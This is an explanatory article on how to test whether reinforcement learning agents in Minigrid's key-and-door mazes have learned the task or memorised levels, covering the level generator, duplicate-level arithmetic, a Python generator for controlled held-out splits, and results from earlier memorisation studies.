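# Generalisation tests in Minigrid key-and-door mazes

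## Memorising a level and learning the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes actions and occasionally receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the actions that led to reward more likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. In most current work the policy is a neural network. The rule is hard to read from the network's weights, so researchers mostly infer it from the agent's behaviour.

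Grid worlds make that inference easier. A grid world is a board of square tiles on which the agent moves one tile at a time. Minigrid is a widely used library of grid worlds that began at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, mainly for graduate students. In *Minigrid & Miniworld*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) explain that they prioritised simple code that users could easily understand and change. In the library's key-and-door task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square.

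An agent that reaches the goal every time in training may have learned to do those three things, or it may have only memorised the boards it trained on. Both kinds of agent get the same training score, so telling them apart requires carefully chosen test boards.

### One episode, step by step

The smallest DoorKey grid measures 5 × 5 tiles. The outer ring is wall, which leaves a 3 × 3 interior, and a dividing wall fills the middle column of that. Each room is therefore a strip of three tiles. Suppose the agent starts in the top tile of the left room, facing down the page. The key lies in the bottom tile of the same room, the locked door sits halfway down the dividing wall, and the goal is the bottom tile of the right room. Call this level A. Eight actions solve it:

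1. Move forward. The agent is now in the middle tile, with the key directly in front of it.
2. Pick up the key.
3. Turn left. For an agent heading down the page, left is the page's right, so it now faces the door.
4. Toggle. The door unlocks and opens.
5. Move forward, into the doorway.
6. Move forward, into the right room.
7. Turn right, to face down the page again.
8. Move forward, onto the goal. The episode ends.

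Every Minigrid task has the same seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the official documentation page for the key-and-door task, marks drop and done as unused. They are still available, but the task needs only the other five. Some actions have no effect in some places, such as moving forward into a wall or picking up when there is nothing to pick up. According to an unofficial *API Reference* for the library, toggling a locked door opens it only if the agent carries a key of the same colour.

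The agent sees only part of the board. *BabyAI* (2018), which introduced a family of instruction-following tasks built on Minigrid, describes the default view as a square of 7 × 7 tiles in the direction the agent faces, including the tile it stands on. Walls and closed doors block sight. The view turns with the agent, so the agent always appears at the centre of the bottom row, facing up, with three tiles to each side, as *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes. At the start of level A the agent can see the key and the door, but it cannot see the goal until the door opens.

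The policy receives three numbers for each tile, which encode the object's type, colour and state. A wall is (2, 5, 0), where 2 stands for wall and 5 for grey. The state number matters for doors, with 0 for open, 1 for closed and 2 for locked. The default view contains 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, and the agent also receives the compass direction it faces and a sentence stating its mission. Objects can be red, green, blue, purple, yellow or grey, though *RIDE* (2020) notes that by default walls are always grey and goals always green. Repainting a key changes one number in one tile, which looks like a small change to a person but may not be small for a neural network. Experimenters can also replace the default view with the full grid or a coloured picture. An agent that sees the full grid has less need for memory, so its results do not carry over directly to an agent with the partial view.

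The reward comes once, at the end. If the agent reaches the goal it receives

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps),

and if time runs out it receives 0. With a limit of 100 steps, the eight-step solution of level A earns 1 − 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.928. An agent that wanders and arrives on the hundredth step still gets 0.1. This makes averages a little treacherous: a mean of about 0.46 could come from an agent that solves half its levels briskly and fails the rest, or from one that solves all of them in about 60 steps. The share of levels solved is worth having next to the mean reward.

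### Levels, generators and seeds

A level is one complete starting situation: the walls, the positions and colours of the objects, the agent's start and the rules. Its layout is the walls and the positions of the doors, keys and goal. Researchers usually create levels with a level generator, a program that produces them at random within fixed limits, rather than drawing them by hand. They control the generator with a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, so the same seed gives the same level.

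The Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* builds a level generator in a few lines of Python. The generator surrounds an empty grid with walls, runs a dividing wall down column 5, sets a locked door into that wall and a matching key beside it, and puts the goal in the bottom right corner. It then places the agent either at a start the user specifies or at random. Only the agent's start can vary, and the tutorial's default setting fixes that too, so every seed gives the same level.

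DoorKey's own generator leaves more to chance, but the point holds for any generator with few possibilities: two different seeds do not guarantee two different levels. It matters because of how experimenters set up a fixed training set. A small add-on in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* makes the environment cycle through a list of seeds, so a list of ten seeds gives at most ten levels, which return in the same order for as long as training lasts. A held-out level is one that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing. An experimenter who holds out seeds and never compares the levels themselves may end up testing on levels the agent already knows. (Minigrid has a function that boils the grid and the agent's state down to a short string, which makes duplicates easy to spot.)

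### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put these ideas into a single formal framework based on the Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. When the agent sees only part of the state, as in Minigrid, the process is partially observable and the model also needs an observation function.

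A *contextual* Markov decision process adds a context, *c*, which picks out the level. The context determines the start, the transitions, the rewards and what the agent observes, while the set of actions is the same in every context. The full state is a pair (*s*, *c*), and *c* stays fixed during an episode, so the probability of moving from (*s*, *c*) to (*s′*, *c′*) is zero whenever *c′* differs from *c*. The door in level A can still go from locked to open during an episode, because whether it is locked is part of *s*.

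In Minigrid, the context can be the seed or a description of the level, such as its grid size, key position and key colour. The choice makes no mathematical difference, but it greatly affects which tests an experimenter can design.

Generalisation comes in with two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. Write R(π, C) for the average score of policy π over levels from the set C, with each level weighted by how likely the generator is to draw it. Training uses levels from C_train only, and the aim is a high R(π, C_test). The test is zero-shot, which means that the agent gets no further training on the test levels. It may still use memory within an episode, for instance to keep track of where it saw the key. The generalisation gap is then

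GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

An agent that averages 0.92 on its training levels and 0.30 on test levels has a gap of 0.62. A small gap does not by itself show that an agent performs well, because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random does about equally badly on both sets and has a gap near zero. The gap can also reflect a difference in difficulty between the training and test levels. In Minigrid, for example, a longer shortest route lowers the best possible score. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, which can break a tie or help someone who cares most that performance after training will not fall far below performance in training.

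### Three agents with the same training score

Suppose that training consisted of level A alone and that three agents each score 0.928 on it.

One agent has stored the eight actions above and runs through them in order, whatever it observes. This works because Minigrid's transitions are deterministic by default, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same place.

Another agent uses its view to work out which known layout it is in and where it stands, then takes the action it has stored for that position. After training on fifty levels, it would have fifty stored routes.

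The last one follows the steps of the task: find the key, open the door, reach the goal. In level A these steps happen to produce the same eight actions.

Now give all three a new level, B. The agent starts in the bottom tile of the left room, facing up. The key is in the top tile of that room, the door is in the top tile of the dividing wall, and the goal has not moved. The replaying agent moves forward and picks up the key, by luck. Then it turns left, which this time means towards the outer wall, toggles nothing, pushes twice against the wall, turns right and steps into the corner. It scores 0, although an experimenter who counted keys collected would have credited it with part of the task. The recognising agent has no stored route for B and will probably act as if it were in whatever known layout looks most similar. The agent that follows the steps finishes in ten actions and scores 0.91.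 (Its gap is 0.018, and it has memorised nothing. B's shortest route is two steps longer.)

A new layout distinguishes the third agent from the other two. Distinguishing the replaying agent from the recognising one requires a change within a familiar layout, for example a different start. If the agent begins level A in the middle tile facing up, the stored list of actions fails, while the recognising agent reads its position from the view and carries on. A single changed start is weak evidence, though, because the replaying agent can still succeed from some starts. If it began in the same tile facing down, its first move forward would bump into the key and do nothing, and the other seven actions would then solve the level.

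Random slips serve the same purpose more systematically. Minigrid has an add-on that, by default, carries out the intended action with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that eight actions in a row are all carried out as intended is about one half, and after most slips the rest of a memorised list of actions is useless.

Repainting the walls of level A, by contrast, changes only a nuisance feature, something the agent sees that doesn't affect which action is right. The replaying agent passes this test perfectly because it ignores what it sees. The recognising agent may fail if it used wall colour to tell levels apart. The agent that has learned least can therefore do best, so a colour test on familiar layouts is weak evidence of how much an agent has learned.

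| Test | Replays a list | Recognises the level | Follows the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A again | passes | passes | passes |
| Layout of A, new agent start | fails, bar luck | passes | passes |
| Level A with random slips | fails often | passes | passes |
| Level A, walls repainted | passes | may fail | passes |
| Level A, key and door in a new colour | passes | may fail | depends on what it takes a key to be |
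| New layout | fails, bar luck | fails, unless a stored route happens to fit | passes |

These are idealised agents, and a trained network may well mix them, using stored routes for familiar levels and something closer to a rule elsewhere. Researchers can look for the recognising kind without any test level by examining the network's internal activity. Garcin, Doran and Guo (2023), in *How The Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-shot Generalisation In Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the mutual information between that activity and the set of training levels, which is roughly how much the activity reveals about which level the agent is in. A high value makes look-up possible but does not prove it, because an agent that follows the steps also has to represent where the key is, and that narrows down the level.

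### Which test levels count

Researchers disagree about how much a test level must differ from the training levels before passing it is good evidence of generalisation. An in-distribution test uses held-out levels from the same generator as the training levels. An out-of-distribution test uses levels that the training generator could never, or almost never, produce. The same level can therefore be in-distribution for one agent and out-of-distribution for another. For example, a level with a purple key is out-of-distribution for an agent whose training generator makes only yellow keys, but in-distribution for one whose generator uses all six colours.

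Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator follows ordinary machine learning practice, where researchers routinely test a model on new examples from the same source as its training data. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this method to mazes. Its generator builds random square mazes between 3 and 25 tiles on a side, and the agent trains on a limited number of them before being tested on others. Such a test detects replaying and recognising, provided the generator makes far more levels than the agent could store. It is also fair to the agent, because the test levels follow the same pattern as the training levels. Reinforcement learning particularly needed this kind of test because researchers had usually evaluated a policy in the same environment it trained in.

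Kirk and colleagues accept part of this. They want held-out seeds to be the standard protocol across reinforcement learning, because they think this matches more real uses than testing on the training environment. But they say that when training draws on all but a few held-out seeds, the protocol tests generalisation only "in a weak sense", ruling out little besides memorising. They object that a seed's number doesn't correspond to any feature of the maze, such as its size or the distance to the door. The experimenter can therefore control little beyond how many seeds go into training, and can't tell from a poor result whether distant keys, narrow corridors or something else caused it.

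A further problem is that whatever the generator holds constant in training stays constant in the test, however many levels are drawn. If every key is yellow and nothing else is, "fetch the key" and "fetch the yellow thing" produce the same behaviour in every level. Fetching the yellow thing could be a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one during training, and an agent with that goal would pass an in-distribution test.

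This is why generalisation tests need controlled changes. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* tests agents with memory on held-out tasks that differ from the training tasks along dimensions chosen in advance. When the context is a description rather than a bare seed, Kirk and colleagues can say how far a test level lies from training. Suppose training uses grids of 6 to 10 tiles on a side, with red keys only in the smaller grids and blue keys only in the larger ones. A new layout of a familiar size, with the usual key colour for that size, is interpolation. A red key in a large grid is combinatorial interpolation, because both values are familiar but the pairing is new. A grid of 16 tiles on a side, or a purple key, is extrapolation. They expect extrapolation to be hardest for properties such as colour, which have no natural order as sizes do, because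 nothing about red and blue indicates what to do with purple.

The other side's best reply is that, as the survey concedes, there is no reason to expect a policy trained with standard methods to act correctly on values it has never encountered. An agent trained only on yellow keys that walks past a purple one has not necessarily memorised anything. Its training rewarded "fetch the key" and "fetch the yellow thing" equally, and it learned the second. Whether this failure counts against the agent depends on whether training gave any grounds for preferring the first rule.

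That seems right, and it limits what a failed out-of-distribution test can show. Such tests are still needed, because no in-distribution test can distinguish those two rules. The in-distribution test should come first. If an agent cannot solve new layouts with yellow keys, its failure on new layouts with purple keys can't be attributed to colour. If it can, the purple keys should go into those new layouts and not the training ones, where an agent that replays a list of actions would pass. Kirk and colleagues recommend this kind of mixed environment for future benchmarks, with random generation providing variety and the experimenter controlling chosen factors. They class Minigrid as purely seed-driven, which is fair to its stock tasks, but a user can write a generator in a few lines and change one of them between training and test.

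## DoorKey: what changes when a level is redrawn

A held-out DoorKey level is a weaker test of generalisation when the generator can make fewer different levels. The smallest grid allows only about fifty, so an agent can see nearly all of them in training even if no one intends it.

### The generator, line by line

Minigrid offers DoorKey in four sizes (5 × 5, 6 × 6, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16), and one short function builds the levels for all of them. Count columns and rows from 0 at the top left, and write *n* for the width of the grid. The function then works in this order:

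1. It makes an empty grid and rings it with wall.
2. It puts the green goal in the bottom right corner of the interior, at column *n* − 2 and row *n* − 2.
3. It draws a column at random from 2 to *n* − 3 and fills it with wall from top to bottom.
4. It puts the agent on a random empty tile to the left of that wall, facing a random direction.
5. It draws a row at random from 1 to *n* − 3 and swaps the wall tile there for a locked yellow door.
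6. It puts a yellow key on a random empty tile to the left of the wall.
7. It sets the mission sentence, which is the same for every level.

Steps 4 and 6 use a placement function that, according to the *API Reference*, tries random tiles within a given rectangle until it finds an empty one. Every free tile is therefore equally likely, and the key can't land on the agent.

The range in step 5 is the least certain item on the list. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, wrote DoorKey as a set of constraints so that an optimisation program could search for valid states. Their constraints match the list on the goal's corner, the range of wall columns and the agent's side of the locked door, but they allow the door in any interior row, while step 5 excludes the bottom one. The narrower range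 follows if the code draws a number between 1 and *n* − 2 and, as is usual in Python, excludes the upper limit. The figures below assume the narrower range, but the conclusions hold for either. Anyone can check the range on their own installation by resetting the 5 × 5 grid with 2,000 different seeds and counting the distinct levels. A count of 48 means the narrower range, and 72 means any interior row.

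### What stays the same in every level

Much of the level stays the same when it is redrawn. There is always one vertical wall with one locked door in it. The agent and the key always start to the left of the door, and the goal is always in the same corner to its right. The key and the door are always yellow, and nothing else is yellow.

Each of these constants allows a shortcut. An agent can head for the bottom right corner without learning what a goal looks like. It never has to choose between two keys, match a key to a lock, or check whether a door is locked before fetching the key. Because these shortcuts don't depend on memorising a level, no number of new seeds could expose them.

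The same holds for a program written by hand or by a language model. *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (2025) prompts a language model for DoorKey pseudocode that solves any valid configuration on any grid, rather than one specific instance. But a program that walks to the bottom right corner once the door is open would solve every level the stock generator can produce, because the generator always puts the goal there. Only a level with the goal somewhere else would show that the program isn't general.

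DoorKey's designers were concerned with sparse reward, which the Farama Foundation gives as the reason the task is hard on its page for DoorKey. The foundation recommends the task for experiments with curiosity and with curriculum learning, in which an agent moves from easier levels to harder ones. Whether the goal ever moves matters little in those experiments.

### Counting the levels

On a 5 × 5 grid the dividing wall can only go in the middle column. The left room has three tiles, so the count is

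2 door rows × 3 agent tiles × 2 remaining key tiles × 4 directions = 48 levels.

On larger grids the wall can move, and the left room grows as it moves right. With the wall in column *w*, the left room has *a* = (*w* − 1)(*n* − 2) tiles, and the number of levels with the wall there is

(*n* − 3) × *a* × (*a* − 1) × 4.

On an 8 × 8 grid, the wall can be in column 2, 3, 4 or 5, which leaves 6, 12, 18 or 24 tiles in the left room. The formula gives 600, 2,640, 6,120 and 11,040 levels for these four room sizes, or 20,400 in total.

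The number of layouts, counted without the agent's tile and direction, matters more than the first count. It is (*n* − 3) × *a* for each wall column.

| Grid | Wall columns | Door rows | Layouts | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 48 |
| 6 × 6 | 2 | 3 | 36 | 816 |
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 5 | 300 | 20,400 |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 13 | 14,196 | 6,568,016 |

If the door can also stand in the bottom row, the level counts rise to 72, 1,088, 24,480 and about 7.07 million.

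Results on the 6 × 6 grid from versions of Minigrid before 2.2.0 need a further check. Version 2.2.0, which the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* date to 23 March 2023, fixed an error in that environment. According to the full entry, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of minigrid*, a hidden variable had set the size to 5 × 5. An experimenter who trained on "5 × 5" and tested on "6 × 6" with an earlier version may therefore have tested on the same 48 levels and recorded the result as a success on a larger grid.

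### How often a new seed is an old level

If an agent is trained on 1,000 seeds of the 8 × 8 grid and tested on other seeds, the share of test levels that repeat training levels is more than twice the 5% or so expected if all 20,400 possible levels were equally likely. The generator picks the wall column first and gives each of the four columns the same chance. The 600 levels with the wall in column 2 therefore share a quarter of all draws, as do the 11,040 levels with the wall in column 5. This makes each column 2 level about 18 times as likely as each column 5 level.

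Write *N*(*w*) for the number of levels with the wall in column *w*. Each of them has probability 1 / (4*N*(*w*)), so the chance that a new seed gives a level already among *k* training seeds is

¼ × the sum over *w* of [1 − (1 − 1 / (4*N*(*w*)))^*k*].

For *k* = 1,000 the four terms in square brackets are 34%, 9%, 4% and 2%, and their average is about 12%. The same calculation works for layouts:

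| Training seeds (8 × 8) | New seed repeats a level | New seed repeats a layout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 53% | over 99.9% |

(With a door allowed in the bottom row, the middle column would read 1.2%, 10.5% and 49%.)

The relevant column depends on what the agent might have stored. An agent that replays one list of actions per level needs the exact starting situation again, so the middle column applies. The recognising agent can start anywhere in a layout it knows well, and after 1,000 training seeds only one test level in twenty has an unfamiliar layout. The 95% is an upper limit, because an agent that has met a layout once may not have stored an action for every tile. But agents wander a lot early in training and cover much of a small room.

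The problem is much worse on the 5 × 5 grid. After 100 training seeds, 88% of new seeds exactly reproduce a training level, and the training set almost certainly contains all six layouts. Seeing all 48 levels takes about 214 seeds on average.

The lookup table that solves every 5 × 5 layout is also tiny. For each layout, an agent that sees the full board needs a stored action for 8 situations before it has the key (two free tiles, four directions), 12 when it has the key and the door is still locked, and 24 when the door is open. That makes 44 entries per layout and 264 across all six. The table does not represent keys or doors, yet it would score perfectly on any number of "unseen" 5 × 5 seeds, so passing on those seeds is no evidence against memorising.

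Repeats are far less likely on the 16 × 16 grid. After 1,000 training seeds, a new seed repeats a training level about 0.1% of the time and a training layout about 11% of the time. After 10,000 seeds, the figures are 1.1% and 57%, so even on this grid a long list of training seeds uses up the new layouts faster than one would expect from the total of 6.5 million levels.

These calculations concern what an agent could store. Only experiments can show whether a trained network does store levels, and how that changes as it trains on more of them.

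### Building a controlled split

The remedy is to split levels instead of seeds. DoorKey has few enough levels to list them all for grids up to 8 × 8. Five values define each level: wall column, door row, agent tile, key tile and direction. Listing each combination once removes the duplicates, and the experimenter then reserves some of the listed levels for testing.

It is better to reserve all levels that share one value of a property, such as the same door row, than to pick test levels at random. With random picks, almost every test level would have near-twins in training that differ only in the direction the agent faces. Holding out door row 3 on the 8 × 8 grid leaves 16,320 levels for training and 4,080 for testing. Every wall column, key tile and agent tile still appears in both sets, so a poor test result suggests that the new door row is the cause.

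The effect of a new wall column is harder to isolate. If the experimenter holds out wall column 5, the test includes keys in column 4, which no training level can contain because in training column 4 is always part of the wall or to its right. A failure could then come from the new wall position or the new key position. Holding out column 3 avoids this, since every key and agent tile it allows also occurs in training with the wall further right. It still changes the size of both rooms, but training includes narrower and wider ones.

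A middle option is to train on every wall column and every door row but leave out certain pairs. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation.

A modified generator for the door-row split takes about thirty lines:

```python
from itertools import product
from minigrid.core.grid import Grid
from minigrid.core.world_object import Door, Goal, Key
from minigrid.envs.doorkey import DoorKeyEnv

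def all_levels(n):
    for wall in range(2, n - 2):
        tiles = list(product(range(1, wall), range(1, n - 1)))
        for door, agent, key, facing in product(
                range(1, n - 2), tiles, tiles, range(4)):
            if agent != key:
                yield wall, door, agent, key, facing

train = [lv for lv in all_levels(8) if lv[1] != 3]
test = [lv for lv in all_levels(8) if lv[1] == 3]

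class ListedDoorKey(DoorKeyEnv):
    def __init__(self, levels, size=8, **kwargs):
        self.levels = levels
        super().__init__(size=size, **kwargs)

    def _gen_grid(self, width, height):
        i = self.np_random.integers(len(self.levels))
        wall, door, agent, key, facing = self.levels[i]
        self.grid = Grid(width, height)
        self.grid.wall_rect(0, 0, width, height)
        self.grid.vert_wall(wall, 0)
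        self.put_obj(Goal(), width - 2, height - 2)
        self.put_obj(Door("yellow", is_locked=True), wall, door)
        self.put_obj(Key("yellow"), *key)
        self.agent_pos, self.agent_dir = agent, facing
        self.mission = self._gen_mission()
```

The experimenter creates one environment with the list `train` and another with the list `test`. Other tests need only small edits, such as changing "yellow" to "grey" in both places to repaint the key and the door. If only one is changed, the level becomes impossible, because the colours have to match.

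This generator draws levels evenly from the list, so 54% of them have the wall in column 5 and only 3% have it in column 2. The stock generator puts the wall in each of those columns a quarter of the time. Either weighting is defensible, as long as training and test use the same one. To restore the stock weighting, the code can draw the wall column first and then a level from that column.

Everything not under test has to stay fixed, and it is easy to change something by accident. The Farama Foundation's tutorial, a natural starting point for a custom generator, lets the agent see through walls to make the program run faster. It also sets its own step limit, which enters the reward formula, and uses the first colour on Minigrid's list for the key and door. Training on stock DoorKey and testing on a level adapted from the tutorial would therefore change the agent's view and the colour as well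 as the intended feature. Building on the DoorKey class, as above, keeps the stock settings.

A second test set, with unfamiliar layouts in the familiar door rows, makes the result easier to interpret. Reserving some key tiles in those rows provides these layouts, and the set separates trouble with new layouts in general from trouble with the reserved door row. The best possible score for each level also helps, and a simple search finds it quickly on grids this small. Comparing regret, the best possible score minus the agent's score, removes the effect of longer or shorter routes through the reserved door row.

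The training method must also keep evaluation levels out of the training data. St-Arnaud and colleagues used their constraints to speed up learning. Their program searched for valid situations in which the agent predicted an unusually high or low return, and added them to the training data. On the 8 × 8 grid, this raised the average score of one Q-learning variant from 0.74 to 1.02, on a version of the task with extra reward for reaching the key and the door. This is reasonable evidence of faster learning, but the gain can't count as generalisation because the program can pick situations from any layout, including those used for evaluation. The method could be used with a controlled split if its constraints excluded the reserved door row.

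Generators built for other purposes sometimes already offer finer control. *A Framework for Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Precedence Specifications* (2026) describes one for key-and-door mazes outside Minigrid. The generator first builds a maze with exactly one path between any two cells, then places doors in hallways on the way from the target back towards the start, and then puts keys in dead ends and corners. The user specifies how many keys are within reach at each stage. Ten keys could come as four and then six, or in eight batches of one or two. An experimenter could train on one pattern and test on another, which DoorKey's single key doesn't allow. But this generator also keeps some things constant, such as always putting the target in the cell farthest from the start, and an agent could learn to rely on that.

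### The other stock environments

Minigrid has several related tasks that vary more than DoorKey does. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door, and the key is in another room. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page lists six colours for the object and six configurations, from one row of small rooms to three rows of larger ones. The mission sentence names the object to pick up and gives no hint of where the key is. The agent therefore has to search, and a route that suits one level will often lead to an empty room in the next. (That page marks the toggle action as unused, which can't be right for a task with a locked door. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page for the BabyAI version says that toggle opens and closes doors. An experimenter who removed the "unused" actions would make the task impossible.)

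LockedRoom has six rooms, one of them locked, according to *gym minigrid*, an older description of the library. The locked room, the key's location and the door colours all vary, and the mission sentence specifies where the agent should look. LockedRoom therefore partly tests instruction following, so the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to keys.

MultiRoom has doors but no keys. It connects rooms in a chain, with the goal in the last one, and varies their sizes, positions and door colours. It can test whether an agent copes with new wall layouts, but not whether it has learned how locks work.

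ObstructedMaze is the hardest of the four. The agent looks for a ball in a set of connected rooms, and in the harder variants the keys are inside boxes and other balls block the doors. Results from before March 2023 are again harder to interpret, because levels were not guaranteed to have a solution until version 2.2.0. An agent may have failed a level in an earlier version because it was impossible.

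## Training on few layouts

To find out whether trained networks store their levels, experimenters train agents on a fixed number of levels, test them on new ones, and repeat this with more training levels. In most cases the training score is close to perfect even with the fewest levels, and the test score rises towards it as levels are added. Most of these experiments used mazes outside Minigrid. In the mazes below, the number of training levels needed to close the gap between the two scores ranges from about 1,000 to about 100,000.

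### One level of Zelda

The early experiment closest to DoorKey used a small version of the dungeons in the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. The player must take a key and leave through a door before an enemy kills it, and earns extra points for killing enemies. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained some agents on one or four of the game's five hand-made levels, and others on a newly generated level in every episode. They used A2C, an older relative of PPO, and repeated each kind of training four times.

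After 60 million steps, agents trained only on level 0 averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on that level. On level 4 they averaged −0.58, while a random agent averaged 0.18. They scored below the random agent on three of the four other hand-made levels and on one of two sets of generated levels. Agents trained only on level 4 scored below the random agent on three of their six test sets.

A score below random means that training hurt performance on the new level. A random agent keeps moving, but a network that applies a learned response in the wrong maze can get stuck or walk into an enemy.

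Agents trained on four levels averaged 1.91 on the fifth, up from −0.58 with a single training level. Justesen and colleagues call the test scores only marginally higher, which seems to understate the improvement, though the same agents scored about 7 to 8 on their training levels.

The study concludes that agents trained on a fixed set of levels merely memorise sequences of actions. The scores can't establish this, because an agent that recognises its levels and looks up a stored route would fail in the same way. The points also measure performance on the key-and-door task only loosely. Even agents trained on generated levels of rising difficulty fought well but only sometimes took the key and left. Justesen and colleagues could not tell whether the mazes were too hard to navigate or the agents had never learned that the key and door were worth reaching.

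### RandomMazes and the long road to no gap

One and four training levels are at the low end of a curve. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* covers the rest of it for a task called RandomMazes, whose mazes are 3 to 25 tiles a side and contain no keys. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which opens walls in random order but skips any wall between two cells that already connect, leaving exactly one route between any two cells. The agent sees the 9 × 9 patch around itself and gets a constant reward if it reaches the goal within 500 steps.

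Every agent trained for 256 million steps, regardless of how many mazes it trained on. The network included an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, so the agent could remember where it had been. The scores below are percentages of mazes solved, averaged over three runs.

| Training mazes | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.2 |
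| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 5.6 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 | −0.5 |

At 20,000 mazes the gap would still be between 6 and 12 points. This may slightly understate the problem, because there are so few different mazes of the smallest sizes that some test mazes must repeat training ones.

The training score also rises with more mazes, even though more mazes are harder to memorise. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the sixteen Procgen video games, found the same in many of them. It attributes this to agents with many levels learning skills that carry over from one training level to the next, so that the easier levels prepare them for the harder ones.

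The number of levels needed depends on the network as well as the maze. In CoinRun, a platform game in the same study as RandomMazes, a small network trained on 4,000 levels had a gap of 12 points, while a deeper one had a gap of 2.

### How much a network can memorise

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same curve on smaller boards and tested how many levels a network could memorise if it had to. The agent collects two objects worth +1 each, avoids two worth −1, and ends the episode by taking a "key", which opens nothing and is worth 0.1, so the best score is 2.1. The agent loses a point if it runs out of time. The simplest boards, called BASIC, are empty 9 × 9 rooms in which only the positions vary.

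They flipped the sign of each object's reward with some probability, to remove anything general to learn. The level's seed determined the flips, so a given level always had the same rewards. At a probability of 0.5, an agent can't tell from an object's appearance whether to take it, and can only do well by remembering the level. The test levels kept their ordinary rewards.

| Training levels (BASIC) | Ordinary rewards: training | Ordinary rewards: test | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: test |
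|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

These figures are for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole board. Each figure averages only the three agents with the best training scores out of twenty, so the results look better than they would across all twenty. Still, the networks learned the arbitrary rewards of 1,000 levels almost perfectly. On harder boards with corridors, the gap under ordinary rewards remained at 1,000 levels.

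The random-reward columns measure how much a network can memorise, and the study provides good evidence that this differs from how much it does memorise under ordinary rewards. Larger convolutional networks fitted the random rewards of 10,000 levels better than fully connected networks did (1.6 against 1.3), but they also generalised better on ordinary boards. With 100 training levels, they scored 1.4 on the test, against 0.9 for the fully connected networks. This is probably because a convolutional filter treats an object the same way wherever it lies, which suits a task where an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

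Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar test for tasks with continuous motion, such as balancing a pole on a cart or throwing a ball into a box. It works like this:

1. Divide the range of one measured quantity, such as the pole's angle, into three equal bins.
2. For each bin, with probability *p*, draw a random multiplier between −1 and 1 and apply it to every reward the agent earns there.
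3. Keep the multipliers fixed for each training seed, but draw new ones for every other seed.
4. Train on the altered rewards and score the agent on the original ones.

With one training seed, the agents learned the altered rewards. With 100 seeds, the agents could not memorise so many conflicting sets of multipliers and learned the original reward instead. In the pole task they did so until *p* reached 1, when none of the original reward was left and performance collapsed.

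The pole task's results are harder to interpret than the maze version's because they are scored on the original reward. Every step in the pole task earns a point, so an agent that keeps the pole up to collect memorised rewards also scores well on the original task, as Zhang, Ballas and Pineau acknowledge. The maze version reports the training score under the random rewards, which measures more directly how much the network memorised.

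An experimenter could adapt the maze version to DoorKey by putting green squares in the top and bottom corners of the right room. One pays and the other ends the episode with nothing. A coin flip, fixed for each layout, decides which. (The right room has to be at least two tiles wide, or one square could block the way to the other.) Suppose the agent always reaches one of the squares, has memorised a share *m* of the training layouts and guesses in the rest. Its success rate is then

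*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, so *m* = 2*s* − 1.

A success rate of 95% would mean that the network had memorised 90% of the layouts, and 50% would mean it had memorised none. Repeating this test with 10, 100 and 1,000 layouts on the 16 × 16 grid would show how many a given network can memorise. As with the boards above, it would not show that the network does memorise them when the task has a rule to learn.

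### Recognising, not replaying

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also tested the overfitted agents on their training levels with "sticky" actions, where the environment repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking its current one with probability 0.25. This ruins a memorised list of actions, but the agents still scored highly. In one example, an agent trained on ten levels reached its goal with this probability raised to 0.99.

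Moving the start hurt that agent's performance more. It solved one of its ten training mazes almost perfectly from the usual start, but from a different tile it spent all 200 steps in a corner, walking into walls. An agent trained on 10,000 levels handled the same start.

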